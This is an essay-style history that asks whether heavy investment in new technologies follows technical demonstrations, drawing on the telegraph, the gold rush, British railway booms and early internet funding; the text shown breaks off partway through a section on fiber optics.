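# Why large investment in new technologies comes late: railways, the internet and artificial intelligence

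## What the claim says and how it can be tested

For years or decades, a few inventors, companies and government agencies usually spend modest sums trying to make a new technology work. Then, within a few years, a large number of investors put in many times as much. British railways had such a surge in investment in the 1840s, telecommunications in the 1990s and artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s. The usual explanation is that investors hold back while nobody knows whether the technology can work, and invest once somebody has shown that it does and large profits seem near. This explanation is plausible but harder to test than it looks.

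The American telegraph is a small example. In January 1838 Samuel Morse sent electrical signals round a two-mile circuit in Morristown, New Jersey. On 24 May 1844 he sent a message forty miles from Washington to Baltimore, over a line that Silva notes was built with a federal grant of $30,000. Private companies were slow to see the telegraph's value. The preface printed in *Telegraph Systems* dates their change of mind to between 1846 and 1850, and describes the hasty wiring of the country as an "era of methodless enthusiasm". By 1851, according to *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*, the census counted 75 companies with 21,147 miles of wire, and ten firms ran lines into New York City.

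The claim that large investment comes late contains three statements. The first is that investment surges after the demonstration, meaning the public trial or result that persuades informed people of the day that the technology works. The second is that the surge comes when it does because the chance of technical failure has fallen. The third is that, since investors were waiting for proof, an observer can learn something from the delay and its end about how near the technology is to wide use.

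The telegraph fits the statement about order but gives much weaker support to the one about cause. In April 1848 New York passed a law that let any number of people form a telegraph company without special approval from the legislature, and History of Computer Communications, an online history, credits the law with a big boost to new firms. Investors may therefore have come because Morse had settled their doubts, or because the law had made it easier to start a company. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2011), in *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation*, offer a rival explanation. They argue that investors back more innovative projects when money is plentiful, so financial markets cause some of the clustering rather than only responding to new technologies.

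*Managing Technical Risk* (Branscomb, Morse and colleagues, 2000) comes closest to direct testimony about cause. The study, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on two workshops with executives, venture investors and academics. It examined two startups whose technology had spent several years in university laboratories, and found that venture firms made major investments "only after technical risk was significantly reduced". This finding rests on only two companies, and some investors at the workshops expressed a different view of technical risk. Richard Burnes of Charles River Ventures said "We love technical risk", because his firm usually knew where to find people who could deal with it. David Morgenthaler said that many good firms would rather take a technical risk than a market risk. These remarks are compatible with the two cases if the investors meant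 familiar engineering problems, but they count against the idea that investors avoid technical risk altogether.

People already use the claim to forecast timing. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, one commenter distinguishes two reasons a collapse in AI investment might matter to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. First, developers would have less money to train new models. Second, the collapse might itself be evidence that AGI is further off, but only if the level of investment was evidence about AGI in the first place.

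### Technical, market and financing risk

Suppose a baker wants to build an oven that bakes a loaf in four minutes. The oven may burn the bread or cost more than any bakery could afford. This is technical risk, the chance that nobody can make a technology work at a useful scale and cost. If the oven works, the townspeople may still prefer the bread they have, or a rival may copy the oven and force down the price of a loaf. This is market risk, the chance that a working technology does not earn enough to repay those who paid for it. Finally, the bank may promise one loan for a trial oven and another for the shop, then stop lending to everybody because of trouble with unrelated loans, even though the trial succeeded and customers want the bread. This is financing risk, the chance that a sound project fails because later investors do not supply the next round of money.

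Practitioners often combine these risks. In a 2009 talk, *Market Risk and Technology Risk*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank defined market risk as whether customers will buy "within my lifetime or funding", which makes financing risk part of market risk. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2016) treat financing risk separately and describe it as "a forecast of limited future funding". The distinction is useful because financing risk can rise or fall even when neither the technology nor customer demand changes.

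The word "risk" is used somewhat loosely here. Branscomb and colleagues follow the economist Frank Knight in reserving it for cases where past experience gives a known probability of failure, and call the rest uncertainty. A team attempting something new has no similar attempts from which to calculate that probability. The statement that technical risk has fallen is therefore usually a judgment by informed people, and rarely a calculation.

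Technical risk counts as retired when the evidence available at the time, not later knowledge, had removed most of it. Branscomb and colleagues distinguish two stages of technical progress. In proof of principle, a team meets a well-defined technical challenge in a research setting. In reduction to practice, it has a working model built to fixed specifications and a production process reliable enough for the team to promise a cost and a schedule. Morse's two-mile telegraph circuit was at most a proof of principle, while a line between two cities was much closer to reduction to practice.

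A technology can reach that point and still lose money. In 1981 Xerox released the 8010, an office computer system with icons and windows. It worked, and tens of thousands of its companion workstation, the 6085, were used inside Xerox, but few outside customers bought the product and the company later abandoned it. Xerox then launched the Liveboard, a computerized whiteboard, believing that a market "had to be out there", and withdrew it after a short trial. James McGroddy, a former research director at IBM, described a different sort of case to the workshops. Superconducting Josephson devices, once a candidate to replace silicon transistors, passed both stages of technical proof but failed commercially because their backers had underestimated how fast silicon would improve.

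Technical risk can also return after it seems resolved. Lord Corporation, a maker of industrial adhesives, was well into developing a seemingly sound invention for a car manufacturer when the customer added a test that the adhesive could not pass. The company had to start looking for another invention. For this reason, most of the practitioners at the workshops doubted that anyone can cleanly separate technical from market risk in a radical innovation. In their view, what "works" means depends on what buyers turn out to want. The separation is a useful simplification for railways or data centers, though some risks will probably be partly technical and partly market.

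Financing risk can remain after a technology is proven to work because investors often pay in steps. Lux Capital's *The Hard (& Easy) Thing About Hard Tech*, a venture firm's account of its own practice, describes releasing money as each company reaches agreed milestones, with later investors paying a higher price because they take less risk. A company funded this way can pass every technical test and still need someone willing to pay for the next step.

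### The gold-rush comparison

People often describe a surge of investment as a gold rush, and the California rush of 1848 and 1849 is a helpful comparison, up to a point. James Marshall found gold at a sawmill in Coloma on 24 January 1848. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012) traces how slowly the news travelled. A San Francisco newspaper printed the story in March, but most residents stayed in the city. By June some four or five thousand miners were at work, and the *New York Herald* carried a report in August. Readers in the East did not believe the first accounts, according to *Wages in California during the Gold Rush* (Margo, 2000). On 5 December President James Polk confirmed them to Congress in his *State of the Union Address*, conceding that the stories would "scarcely command belief" without the reports of officers who had visited the diggings. An estimated eighty to ninety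 thousand people a year set out for California in 1849 and 1850.

Margo describes two opposing motives among the migrants. They could not recover the cost of the journey, so they had a reason to wait for better information, but the first to arrive would get the easy gold, so they also had a reason to hurry. Official confirmation weakened only the reason to wait, which helps explain why so many people moved at once. Economists have built formal models of the same choice for investors.

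Anyone who could get to the goldfields could mine. The federal government had abolished its system for managing minerals on public land, and fortune seekers believed, in Clay and Wright's words, that gold was "free for the taking". As more people arrived, the gains per person shrank. The average daily find fell from $20 to $8 by 1851, according to the Oakland Museum of California. Wages also fell after an initial rise. Margo's table *Daily and monthly wages in California for common labor, artisans, and clerks* shows a common laborer earning $1.00 a day in 1847, $7.17 in 1849 and $3.32 in 1852. Although the gold was real, Clay and Jones (2008), in *Migrating to Riches?*, found from census records that the average miner gained little or nothing, while migrants who did other work gained a lot.

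The comparison has limits. Gold had a ready buyer, so a miner who found some faced almost no market risk, whereas the owner of a new railway or computer network has to find customers. Panning was already a known technique, so the doubt in 1848 was over how much gold there was and whether to trust the reports. Miners also used up the deposits, while an invention is still available after a firm uses it. Competition can still reduce the profits from a technology, as happened when some fifty telegraph companies drove prices down.

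### Three dates for every case

Comparing railways with the internet or AI requires measuring each in the same way. Three dates, those of the demonstration, the surge and the peak, are enough for a first test. The surge date is the first year in which investment is more than twice its level of two years earlier, which means average growth of more than about 41 percent a year. If investors put in $10 million, $12 million and $21 million in successive years, the surge date is the third year. The peak is the year of highest investment before a fall, so a boom that is still going on has no peak yet. A rise from $1 million to $3 million would also count as a surge, so the sums have to appear beside the dates.

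The date of the demonstration is the hardest to set. If a historian picks whichever trial came just before the investment, the claim about order cannot be proved wrong. The date has to come from other evidence, such as newspapers, official inquiries or engineers' opinions, written before anyone knew how the investment would turn out. Private industry took eight to twelve years to grasp the telegraph's importance if we count from Morse's test of 1838, but two to six if we count from the Baltimore line.

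The California gold rush raises a similar difficulty about who counts as informed. If we measure migration instead of investment, the demonstration for the eastern states came in December 1848, the surge in 1849 and the peak in 1852, when the number of miners and the output of gold were both highest. For people already in California, the demonstration came by May 1848, and they left for the goldfields within weeks. Some of the easterners' delay was due to winter rather than doubt, because the overland route was nearly impassable and most parties could not leave before April.

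If investment in a technology surged before the demonstration, that would contradict the claim, for that technology, that the demonstration comes first. If the surge came long after, when informed people had already agreed for years that the technology worked, that would suggest that market risk, financing risk or some practical obstacle had been holding investors back.

### Three threats to the claim

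Even if the dates show large investment following a demonstration, they could mislead, most obviously because building costs more than research. Investors who knew from the first day that railways would work would still have spent most of their money late, since track costs more than trials. At Xerox, about a fifth of the research and development budget went to research and advanced technology and about four fifths to developing products, and a single product could cost half a billion dollars. The economist F. M. Scherer, who took part in the workshops, described a typical project as one in which uncertainty declines while spending accelerates. He added that a firm does well to test whether the technology works first, because the test is cheap and the firm can stop after spending only a fraction of the planned total. The cheap steps therefore tend to be the uncertain ones, and a chart of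 spending cannot show whether they came first because they were cheap or because they were uncertain. Other evidence might separate the two explanations. If construction costs alone explained the delay, research spending should not jump after a demonstration, and investors who had earlier declined to pay should not have given technical doubt as their reason. Cases in which investors paid for large-scale construction before anyone had shown that the technology worked also help, because they show that waiting is a choice.

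Failed technologies tend to be forgotten. Steve Kent, chief scientist at the research company BBN, pointed out at the workshops that when a startup's big project fails, the company usually closes and only its former employees remember what it learned. The telegraph business began with sixty-two technical alternatives and ended with three, and few people today could name even those. Forgetting technologies that attracted large sums early but never worked makes late investment look more common than it was. People also forget technologies that were convincingly demonstrated but then attracted no investors, so demonstrations seem to have triggered investment more reliably than they did. Datasets that include failures can therefore test the claim better than a handful of famous successes can.

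The remaining threat is hindsight. Because everyone now knows the technology worked, it is easy to say that technical risk was mostly gone by a certain year. Branscomb and colleagues warn that Scherer's orderly sequence is itself "seen in hindsight", and that the actual work skips back and forth between technical and commercial problems. Private spaceflight is an example. In 2009 The Space Review's *Can the private sector make a breakthrough in space access?* made a strong version of the claim about late investment. It argued that venture investors want a working prototype before they pay, and that government agencies had paid to bring the internet to that stage. It also predicted that private attempts at cheap spaceflight would probably keep failing, as Kistler Aerospace and Rotary Rocket had, and named SpaceX among the companies then trying. SpaceX had put its first rocket into orbit the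 year before, and it later became the busiest launch company in the world. A historian today might well choose that first orbital flight as the demonstration, but the article is evidence that at least one person who followed the field closely did not see it that way in 2009.

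## British railways, 1825 to 1850

Many capable people once doubted steam railways. In March 1825, six months before the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in the north of England, Sir John Barrow ridiculed the idea of carrying passengers at eighteen or twenty miles an hour, writing in the *Quarterly Review* that people would as soon ride on a rocket. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, notes that Barrow did not oppose progress and was right about many other things. By 1850 Britain had 6,621 miles of railway. Many of the people who had paid for it had lost heavily, for reasons that had little to do with Barrow's objections.

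### What engineers doubted before 1830

Horses had pulled wagons along rails at British mines for generations, but people doubted whether steam could replace them over long distances. Some engineers feared that smooth iron wheels would spin on smooth iron rails. John Blenkinsop, who managed a colliery near Leeds, patented a toothed rail in 1811 to prevent this, but William Hedley's trials at Wylam colliery soon showed that a heavy engine gripped smooth rails well enough on gentle slopes. Engines heavy enough to grip also cracked cast-iron rails. The rolled wrought-iron rails that John Birkinshaw patented in 1820 bore the load much better.

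Boilers remained a serious weakness. Most early locomotives heated their water through one or two wide flues, which left too little surface for the fire to heat, so they could not make steam fast enough to keep up speed. In the 1820s many good engineers preferred fixed engines, which stood beside the track and hauled the wagons by rope. A fixed engine could be as large as its owner liked, so it could make enough steam, but a single breakdown would stop the whole line.

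The Stockton and Darlington, about 25 miles long, opened in September 1825 and showed that locomotives could pull coal trains, but not that they were the best way to do so. Horses and fixed engines worked alongside them for years, and the locomotives gave so much trouble that the managers seriously considered going back to horses. Some other lines did give up steam. In Branscomb and colleagues' terms, the Stockton and Darlington was a proof of principle, still some way short of reduction to practice. Its main promoter, Edward Pease, covered the line's rising costs with money from his family and fellow Quakers, and ended up with a controlling stake. At the end of the decade the line was paying a dividend of only 5 percent.

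The Liverpool and Manchester Railway was a bigger gamble. Parliament authorized the thirty-mile line in 1826, when its promoters did not know whether horses, locomotives or fixed engines would pull the trains. They first estimated the cost at £510,000, but it eventually came to two and a half times as much. Merchants and manufacturers desperate for better transport backed the project, but according to Odlyzko it nearly failed. A substantial government loan helped to save it, as did a large investment from the Marquess of Stafford, even though he received the profits of a competing canal.

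These investors paid for large-scale construction before anyone had settled the main technical question, which of three kinds of power to use. This counts against the claim that investors wait for proof, but less than it first seems to, because the cuttings, bridges and rails would have been useful with any of the three. If the locomotive had failed, the owners would still have had a usable, though slower, railway.

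In the spring of 1829 two engineers, James Walker and John Rastrick, advised the directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway to use fixed engines to haul trains. The directors were not convinced, and offered £500 for a locomotive that could pull three times its own weight at ten miles an hour. The trials took place that October at Rainhill, near Liverpool. Each locomotive had to run back and forth on a short level course for about seventy miles, roughly the distance from Liverpool to Manchester and back. The *Novelty* and the *Sans Pareil* broke down. The *Rocket*, entered by George Stephenson and his son Robert, finished with an average above the required speed and at times reached nearly thirty miles an hour. Twenty-five copper tubes carried hot gases through the water in its boiler, giving the fire far more surface to heat.

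The prize at the Rainhill trials was a tenth of one percent of the line's first estimated cost. The directors held the trials after the earthworks, the reverse of the order F. M. Scherer recommends, which is to do the cheap test before the expensive building.

### What the Liverpool and Manchester proved

Informed opinion changed quickly after the Rainhill trials. In March 1830, six months before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, the civil engineer George Buchanan published an article based on the trials and on his own journeys on the Stockton and Darlington. He was sure that the public would travel by fast train, but he advised against haste because he thought railways could pay only where traffic was already heavy.

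The line opened on 15 September 1830 and made money from the start, mostly from passengers, which its promoters had not planned. An early prospectus had not mentioned passengers, and a later one had counted on winning half of those who went by coach. Practically all of them switched to the train, and many people travelled who had never taken the coach. Goods traffic fell short of expectations because the canal cut its charges and improved its service.

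In October 1830 the promoters of a railway between Edinburgh and Glasgow expected £17,600 a year from passengers. In December, after the Liverpool and Manchester had published some results, they raised their forecast to £48,000. No engineering discovery came between the two estimates. The Liverpool and Manchester's opening had reduced technical risk by showing that locomotives could run a daily service between two cities, but it seems to have reduced market risk at least as much.

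### The boom of the 1830s

During the stock market boom of 1824 and 1825, promoters sought about £25 million from the public for railways, around 7 percent of all the money that new companies were asking for. Almost none of those lines were built at the time. Doubts about the technology may have been one reason, but new companies of almost every kind failed after the market crashed in December 1825, so the episode does not show what investors would have done without the crash.

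Railway plans became much larger after 1830. The London and Birmingham Railway, which went before Parliament in the spring of 1832, was expected to cost £2.5 million. At 111 miles, it would be almost four times as long as the line whose success had inspired it, and skeptics thought it absurd to compare the two. Parliament authorized 201 miles of new railway in 1835, 956 in 1836 and 544 in 1837. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, count fifty-nine new railways in this boom, with about £36.4 million of capital.

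Investors made most of these commitments before any long line was running. The London and Birmingham did not fully open until 1838, and it cost about twice its estimate. Odlyzko (2016) observes that much of the British network dates from a time when people knew little about how far the technology would improve or how much demand there would be. Rainhill had persuaded engineers, and enough investors to start a boom, but hostile writers still raised technical objections. At the end of 1835 the newspaper *John Bull* warned that a schoolboy's marble on the track could throw a train into the valley below, and claimed that many of the Liverpool and Manchester's passengers had come only out of curiosity.

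Share prices fell in the financial panic of 1837, but spending kept rising until 1839, when it reached £11.0 million, or 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). It kept rising because shareholders had agreed to pay for whole railways, and the railways were only half built. *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) gives the example of a shareholder in the London and South Western Railway. In June 1835, the owner of a single share had paid in £10 and could have sold the share for £5.50. By the end of 1843, an owner who had met every demand for money and taken up the new shares the company offered him had paid in £95.50 and held shares worth £172.

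That line did better than most. For a large group of railways, the average return on shareholders' money was 4.44 percent in 1843 and 5.07 percent in 1844, when government bonds paid about 3 percent. These returns were satisfactory, but they came after a long wait and were well below the 10 to 15 percent that promoters had promised. By 1845, however, one observer called the older companies "triumphant successes", and many investors seem to have agreed.

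### The mania of the 1840s

Hardly anyone expected a second boom. By the early 1840s James Walker, who had recommended fixed engines in 1829, was president of the Institution of Civil Engineers. He told young engineers to prepare to work abroad, since railways already connected the principal towns. In September 1843 the *Economist* wrote that most of the great English lines were complete. The table gives Odlyzko's figures for both booms. The percentages are his investment figures divided by his estimates of GDP.

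| Year | Miles authorized | Investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1836 | 956 | 3.3 | 0.6% | 403 |
| 1837 | 544 | 6.0 | 1.2% | 540 |
| 1838 | 49 | 10.7 | 2.1% | 743 |
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 |
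| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 |

Measured against other estimates of national income, railway investment peaked slightly lower, at 6.7 percent in 1847. By 1850 Parliament had authorized £362.8 million of railway capital, according to *The Railway Mania of the 1860s*, but Odlyzko puts the amount invested by then at £245.8 million. Many of the approved lines were never built. Campbell and Turner's index of railway shares peaked well before the spending did, on 8 August 1845, and had lost two thirds of its value by April 1850.

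By 1844 people knew that trains worked, so a fall in technical risk cannot explain much of this surge, which peaked four times as high as the first. Early that year, a House of Commons committee under William Gladstone gave other reasons, including plentiful capital, better trade, landowners who now wanted railways near them, and recent disasters in foreign investment. Good harvests and low interest rates helped too. The committee also said that estimates of the cost of new lines had fallen, and that promoters could now make these estimates with "comparative certainty". These points come closest to a fall in technical risk, but they concern what a railway would cost rather than whether it would work.

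### Part-paid shares and calls

Spending peaked two years after share prices because railway investors paid for their shares in instalments. Suppose that in the autumn of 1845 a Leeds merchant applies for ten £50 shares in a new company. He puts down a deposit of 10 percent, or £50, and receives a certificate known as scrip. The promoters then have until 30 November to submit their plans to Parliament, which considers them in the first half of 1846. If Parliament refuses, the company closes and returns whatever it has not spent on lawyers and surveyors. If Parliament agrees, the company starts building, often about a year later, and every few months it sends each shareholder a demand, known as a call, for perhaps £3 or £5 a share. The calls continue until the merchant has paid the remaining £450.

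Part-paid shares magnified gains and losses. If traders decide that a £50 share will be worth £55 once fully paid, an investor who has paid only £5 of the price holds a share worth about £10. A rise of a tenth in the value of the railway has doubled his money, and a fall of a tenth would have wiped it out. Gareth Campbell (2010), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, compared the prices of part-paid and fully paid shares in the same companies and found that investors did value them in this way. People who subscribed to new railways in 1845 and sold on the first day of trading made an average of 106.7 percent more than the market did that day. Their gains would have been fairly modest if they had paid for the shares in full.

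Paying for shares in instalments also let investors promise far more money than they had handed over. At the peak of the market, nearly two hundred new railways had shares on the London exchange, but the deposits they had collected would have paid for fewer than twenty. The rest came due between 1846 and 1848, when food was short and, in the autumn of 1847, the banking system was close to collapse. Campbell found that share prices fell substantially in the weeks when companies called for instalments. A shareholder who did not pay could be sued or lose his shares, and many chose to give up their shares. Of the 7,500 shares that the Cheltenham and Great Western originally issued, only 5,693 were left by 1843.

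Calls resemble staged financing, except that railway shareholders had in principle agreed at the start to pay the whole sum, however badly the previous stage had gone. The large spending of 1847 is therefore weak evidence of what investors believed that year, because most of the decisions behind it were made between 1844 and 1846.

Calls on shareholders for more capital explain the long slide in prices better than they explain the first fall. Railway shares lost about 18 percent between August and November 1845, before most of the new companies could have started building. The potato blight, a rise in the Bank of England's lending rate from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, and a large number of new railway plans all came in those months. Later, many shareholders blamed the calls for the whole decline and believed that prices would recover if construction stopped. Odlyzko thinks they were wrong, because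 by then the lines could not have earned enough with or without further calls.

### Could investors have known?

Odlyzko argues that investors could have seen with ordinary arithmetic that their hopes were too high. British railways took in about £6 million in 1845. Enthusiasts were planning a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles, and he estimates that their hopes implied revenue of £60 million by about 1850, more than a tenth of GDP. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Investors also had a respectable method of forecasting. "Traffic takers" counted the coaches and wagons on a route and estimated how much more traffic a railway would bring. In 1838 they predicted that the Edinburgh and Glasgow railway would earn £82,600 a year from passengers, and in 1844–45 it earned £82,300. For the new lines of the mania, they projected profits of only about 7 percent. Investors were hoping for 10 percent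 and dismissed these projections as too cautious, but even 7 percent proved far too high.

He attributes the mistake to the boom of the 1830s, when skeptics wrongly predicted that the passengers would not come. In the 1840s critics mostly dropped the subject and asked instead where builders would find enough money, labor and iron. *The Times* led with the question of money in July 1845. When the predicted shortages did not stop construction, the critics lost credibility, and few people noticed that this time demand would fall short.

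In *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, Campbell (2012) tested whether railway shares were more expensive, relative to their dividends, than shares in other industries. He made the comparison for each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, using the share prices and dividends of the railways already operating and of the twenty-two largest non-railway companies. A high price can be reasonable if dividends are about to grow, so he allowed for the growth that actually followed, as well as for each company's size and the riskiness of its shares.

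Whether railway shares look overpriced depends on how many years of future growth Campbell allows for. If he allows for none, they were significantly overpriced in 80 of the 417 weeks. That number falls to zero if he allows for two years of growth and rises to 41 if he allows for six. Dividends at the established railways rose from 4.4 percent of paid-in capital at the start of 1843 to 7.3 percent in July 1847, then fell to 2.9 percent at the end of 1850. Campbell concludes that investors were short-sighted but rational. They forecast the next couple of years well, priced railways in line with other investments on that basis, and could hardly have foreseen the blight or the number of lines Parliament would approve.

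Campbell and Turner studied who these investors were, using lists of subscribers to new railways that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Clergymen and women, often portrayed as naive investors, had pledged 1.2 percent of the capital, and merchants 30.7 percent. The second list left out anyone who had subscribed less than £2,000, so it misses small investors at the height of the boom. Subscribers could also sell to less experienced people later. Still, the lists make it hard to blame the mania on amateurs. This is consistent with Odlyzko's account, which includes Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill among the people who were mistaken. In an earlier paper, *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, Campbell and Turner (2010) also tested a theory that others had applied to American railroad shares, in which prices drop because wide adoption of a technology spreads its risk across the economy. They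 found little support for it in Britain.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that the new lines earned poor returns and that investors failed to foresee this. Campbell's two-year result shows that investors paid attention to dividends, which is evidence against a blind frenzy. But it does not show that two years was a sensible horizon for buying a share in a railway that would take three or four years to build. His main test also leaves out the new companies, which accounted for most of the spending but had no dividends to measure. For these he could only compare share prices with the capital paid in, a measure he calls imperfect.

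Odlyzko's £60 million is also open to objection. He inferred it from the plans of many competing promoters, and an investor in one of three rival lines need not have believed that all three would open. He holds that investors could have been certain of trouble by the middle of 1846, but admits that the case for the middle of 1845, just before prices peaked, is less conclusive. By that timetable, people who bought in August 1845 have a fair excuse, and a much better one than the investors who kept established railway shares steady all through 1846, after Parliament had approved another 4,538 miles.

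### The atmospheric railway

One part of the railway boom did involve an unproven technology, the atmospheric railway, whose trains had no locomotive. Engines beside the line pumped the air out of a pipe between the rails. A piston under the first carriage fitted inside the pipe, and the pressure of the air behind pushed it along. An arm joined the piston to the carriage through a slot in the top of the pipe, and a greased leather flap resealed the slot after the train passed.

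Samuel Clegg and the brothers Jacob and Joseph Samuda tried the atmospheric system on half a mile of track in west London in 1840. A line of less than two miles at Dalkey, near Dublin, began carrying passengers in 1844. The line worked, but two of the best engineers in Britain drew opposite conclusions from it. Robert Stephenson thought the system would be uneconomic on most routes. Isambard Kingdom Brunel recommended it for the South Devon Railway between Exeter and Plymouth, and the directors agreed. Atmospheric trains began running on part of that line in September 1847. The leather seal deteriorated and let air in, and the pumping engines burned much more coal than Brunel had expected. The company abandoned the system after a year, having spent more than £400,000 on it. The London and Croydon Railway had already given up its own version.

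Here investors paid for construction on a commercial scale after little more than a proof of principle, so they did not always wait for technical proof. But the sum was only about one percent of what British railways spent in 1847. The shareholders had also invested in a railway to Plymouth and left its engineer to choose the form of power. When the pipe failed, the South Devon ran locomotives on the same track. The Liverpool and Manchester had also started building before settling how to power its trains, and its directors are famous for their foresight because the locomotive worked.

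### The dates and the losses

For railways, the best date for the demonstration is 1829 to 1830. Buchanan's article shows that a well-informed engineer was convinced by March 1830, and the jump in the Edinburgh and Glasgow estimates shows that promoters were convinced by December. The surge is harder to date. The first year in which investment was more than twice its level of two years earlier was 1832 if one trusts a figure of zero for 1830, when the Liverpool and Manchester was still being finished, and 1833 otherwise. Total investment was below £1 million in both 1832 and 1833.

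| | Demonstration | Surge | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom of the 1830s | 1829–30 | 1832 or 1833 (under £1 million); £3.3 million by 1836 | 1839 (£11.0 million) |
| Mania of the 1840s | 1829–30 | 1845 (£13.1 million) | 1847 (£43.9 million) |

The first boom fits the claim about order. Parliament and the time needed to plan a long line partly explain its delay of a few years. The second boom came about fifteen years after the demonstration and followed the first good dividends from the lines of the 1830s, which suggests that its investors were waiting for evidence about profits.

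Market risk ruined investors in the railway mania of the 1840s. Odlyzko reports that the mania's lines cost about 50 percent more than planned, took in 30 to 40 percent less revenue, and spent 50 percent of that revenue on running the trains instead of the expected 40 percent. Together, these errors reduced a projected return of 7 percent to about 2.5 percent, less than a government bond paid. The extra construction cost reduced returns about as much as the shortfall in traffic did. Investors should have expected it, because railways in the 1830s had typically cost twice what their engineers estimated.

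The trains on these lines ran well, but the lines earned little. In 1849 a committee of inquiry examined the York and North Midland Railway, whose chairman, George Hudson, had by then been accused of fraud. Campbell cites the committee's finding that the parts of the network authorized before the mania were earning 7.0 percent, while those authorized in 1845 were earning 0.6 percent and those authorized in 1846 less than 0.1 percent. Charlotte Brontë wrote at the end of 1849 that her shares in the company, once priced at £120, were down to £20.

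## The internet and telecoms, 1969 to 2002

The Americans who paid for fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s made the same mistake as the railway shareholders of the 1840s. Their network worked, but they expected far more traffic than came. The funding before the boom was different, because merchants, manufacturers and Quaker families had risked their own money on the first steam railways, while the US government paid for most of the experiments that led to the internet.

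### Public money and the early doubts

A telephone call holds a line open from beginning to end. Computers send data in short bursts, so a line held open for them is idle most of the time. Packet switching avoids this waste by cutting a message into small units, each with its destination address. Computers at the junctions of the network send each unit on by whatever route is free.

Many telephone engineers were skeptical of packet switching. Robert Taylor, who ran computing research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), recalled that in 1967 some engineers at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, said it "wouldn't work". His recollection dates from 1988 and appears in the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). It is consistent with the decision by the computer makers IBM and Control Data not to bid when ARPA invited firms to build a trial network.

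ARPA gave the contract to BBN, which installed the first switching computer at the University of California at Los Angeles in September 1969. By 1975 the network, known as the ARPANET, had nearly a hundred nodes. ARPA had wanted its contractors to share expensive computers, but they mostly used the network to send each other e-mail. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway had similarly planned for goods and attracted passengers.

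It was still unclear whether different kinds of networks could exchange data. In 1973 Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf described TCP/IP, a common set of rules for doing this. ARPA paid teams at Stanford, BBN and University College London to turn the rules into working software, and the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in 1983.

Nobody had yet shown that TCP/IP could serve a whole country. In 1986 the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened NSFNET, a network linking its supercomputer centers, and traffic soon overloaded it. The following year the NSF chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Milgrom, in *How the Net Was Won*, writes that commercial providers deeply doubted that TCP/IP, a set of rules nobody owned, would work on a large scale, and suspects that their doubts were partly self-interested. IBM nevertheless built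 the routers, the machines that pass data between networks, and wrote their software for free. MCI supplied lines at reduced rates. MCI executive Richard Liebhaber later said of the partners' preparation, "We had ideas, but that was about it." The new backbone opened in July 1988 with 217 networks connected. More than 50,000 were connected when the NSF retired it in April 1995, according to the project's final report, *NSFNET*.

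IBM and MCI had therefore put in money and staff before anyone knew whether such a network could grow, although the sums were small for companies of their size. IBM's next decision is harder to reconcile with the idea that investors were waiting for technical proof. It was several years ahead in building routers, yet it left the market to Cisco because others at IBM expected proprietary networks to win. By the late 1980s IBM was already earning several billion dollars a year from its own proprietary system. Private money had gone into computer networks well before the internet boom, but into closed ones whose owners could charge for them.

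Two public laboratories made the internet easy to use. In May 1991 Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau released the web at CERN, the European physics laboratory. In 1993 Marc Andreessen, at an NSF-funded center in Illinois, developed Mosaic, a browser that let people follow links by pointing and clicking. Private investment also faced a legal obstacle, because NSF policy barred purely commercial traffic from its backbone. Congress loosened the restrictions in 1992, and the last of them ended in April 1995.

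Press (2009), in *Amount of funding from ARPA?*, collected estimates of what the federal government had spent.

| Project | Federal cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| ARPANET | 25.0 |
| CSNET, a network for university computer scientists | 5.0 |
| NSFNET backbone | 57.9 |
| NSF grants to connect colleges | 30.0 |
| NSF international connections | 6.6 |
| Total | 124.5 |

The total is certainly too low. After another member of the mailing list remembered larger sums, Press conceded that the ARPANET figure must be based on a narrow definition. The table also leaves out the $5 million that Michigan promised, the contributions of IBM and MCI, and what universities spent on their own connections. A broader count might include part of the $8 billion that the government spent on SAGE, an air-defense system that trained thousands of programmers. Even so, private spending was far larger than public spending.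 According to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), Kevin O'Hara, a co-founder of the fiber company Level 3, recalled spending about $110 million a week during the boom, a rate that would match the whole federal total in eight days.

### Many signals in one fiber

The physics of fiber developed separately, largely in universities and telephone companies' laboratories. Light fades as it travels through glass, so in the 1980s a long line needed a repeater every few dozen miles to turn the light into an electrical signal, clean it up and turn it back into light. In 1987 David Payne's group at the University of Southampton and researchers at Bell Laboratories demonstrated amplifiers that strengthen light directly, using fiber that contains the element erbium. One such amplifier can strengthen many wavelengths at once, which made it much cheaper to use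 wavelength multiplexing, the technique of sending many signals down the same fiber, each on its own wavelength.

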